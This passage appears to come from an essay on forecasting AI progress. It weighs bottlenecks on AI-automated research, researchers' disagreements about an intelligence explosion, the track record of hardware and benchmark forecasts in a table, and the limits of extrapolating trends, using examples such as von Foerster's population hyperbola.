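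He expects automation to compress about six years of progress, the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-6, into one year. Thorstad's point about bottlenecks helps show how demanding this is. If a tenth of the research process can't go any faster, perhaps because chips take time to make, the whole process can speed up at most tenfold. To fit six years into one, the other nine-tenths would have to go about 13.5 times as fast. If a fifth can't go faster, the limit is fivefold, and six years of progress can't fit into one however good the AI is.

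Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that the feedback will be so strong. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (27 November 2026), he gave a 10–20% chance that, within three years, AI would start a long run of rapid software progress without needing more computing power. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will completely automate AI research in 2027. They agreed that even a 10–20% chance is high enough to need a serious plan.

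METR's findings make it hard to dismiss the feedback, but they are stronger evidence about f than about g. When a company first uses AI heavily in research, it could get a single jump in speed, which the growing difficulty of the work then offsets. We can't distinguish that from the start of an intelligence explosion with only one year of faster progress.

### The forecasting record

Extrapolation has worked well for hardware. Legg predicted in 2009 that the fastest supercomputer would reach about 10¹⁸ calculations per second by 2020. The record in 2020 was 4.4 × 10¹⁷, and a machine passed 10¹⁸ in 2022. Moravec estimated that matching the brain would take 10¹⁴ instructions per second, and he expected that much computing to cost $1,000 in the 2020s. In 2022 Nvidia sold a $1,600 graphics processor that did about 8 × 10¹³ calculations per second in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Kurzweil's estimate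 for the brain was a hundred times higher, so by the same standard his prediction that $1,000 would buy that much computing by 2023 was much too early.

Predicted dates for human-level AI have a worse record. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and in 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky extended hardware trends to predict a singularity by 2021, a forecast he later gave up. Legg's distribution peaked at 2025, and that year ended without agreement that AI had reached human level, but his average of 2028 could still prove right. That would be impressive, since Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. But Legg also relied on his knowledge of neuroscience and machine learning, so his success wouldn't show that the hardware curve was enough to predict the date.

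More recent forecasts of measured progress have mostly been too cautious. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of these forecasts in October. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well. The table also includes two results from Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading of *AI 2027*, their scenario of extremely fast progress.

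| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |
| Competitive programming (LiveCodeBench Pro) | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Bug fixes (SWE-bench Verified) | 85% by mid-2025 (*AI 2027*) | 74.5% |
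| Bug fixes (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% by the end of 2025 (a survey) | 81% |

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also didn't appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can be as big an advance as one from 10% to 20%.

FrontierMath shows how much the second mistake matters. The best score was at most 2% in November 2024 and 27% in August 2025. If it had kept gaining the same number of percentage points each month, it would have reached 63% by September 2026. If the odds of success had kept growing by the same factor each month, it would have reached 96%, close to the actual score of 94%. This calculation has the benefit of hindsight, and corrections to the test raised the later scores, but a forecaster in 2025 could have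 made either projection from the same two results.

The bug-fixing forecasts show that people sometimes expect too much progress. Overall, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in February that progress on the quantities they could measure was about 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*, and they raised this to about 75% in July, which is a good result for a scenario meant to be aggressive. People who study AI-driven research have instead expected too little. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's estimate for Anthropic.

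People can forecast AI's test scores correctly and still misjudge how much of a job it can do, and bold predictions about AI's effects have done much worse than forecasts of test scores. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by August, and only one had come true, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The failures included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that it would make radiologists obsolete by 2021. Five predictions chosen for their prominence are a poor sample, but Todd's results are consistent with them, since most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

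### Correct forecasts from incomplete theories

A successful extrapolation is evidence that whatever produced a trend is still producing it, but much weaker evidence of what the trend measures. Babylonian astronomers used an 18-year cycle to predict lunar eclipses without knowing that the Earth's shadow causes them. Similarly, a forecaster could predict FrontierMath scores correctly whether models were gaining one general ability, several separate ones or more practice at similar problems.

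A long run of success does not guarantee that a trend will last. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to estimates of the world's population over about two thousand years. Their formula gave an infinite population on 13 November 2026. Thorstad uses this forecast as a warning, and the warning is stronger because the formula was fairly accurate at first. For 1990 it gives 5.0 billion people, and the actual number was about 5.3 billion. Anyone checking it that year would have seen three decades of good predictions, although birth rates had already been falling for a generation.

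A demographer who tracked birth rates would have noticed the change much earlier. In 1975, Moore similarly separated the causes of chips' growth and lowered his forecast before the trend broke. To do the same for AI, researchers would need to know how much of the recent growth came from computing power, data, reinforcement learning and AI's own research. AI companies have most of that information and treat much of it as a trade secret.
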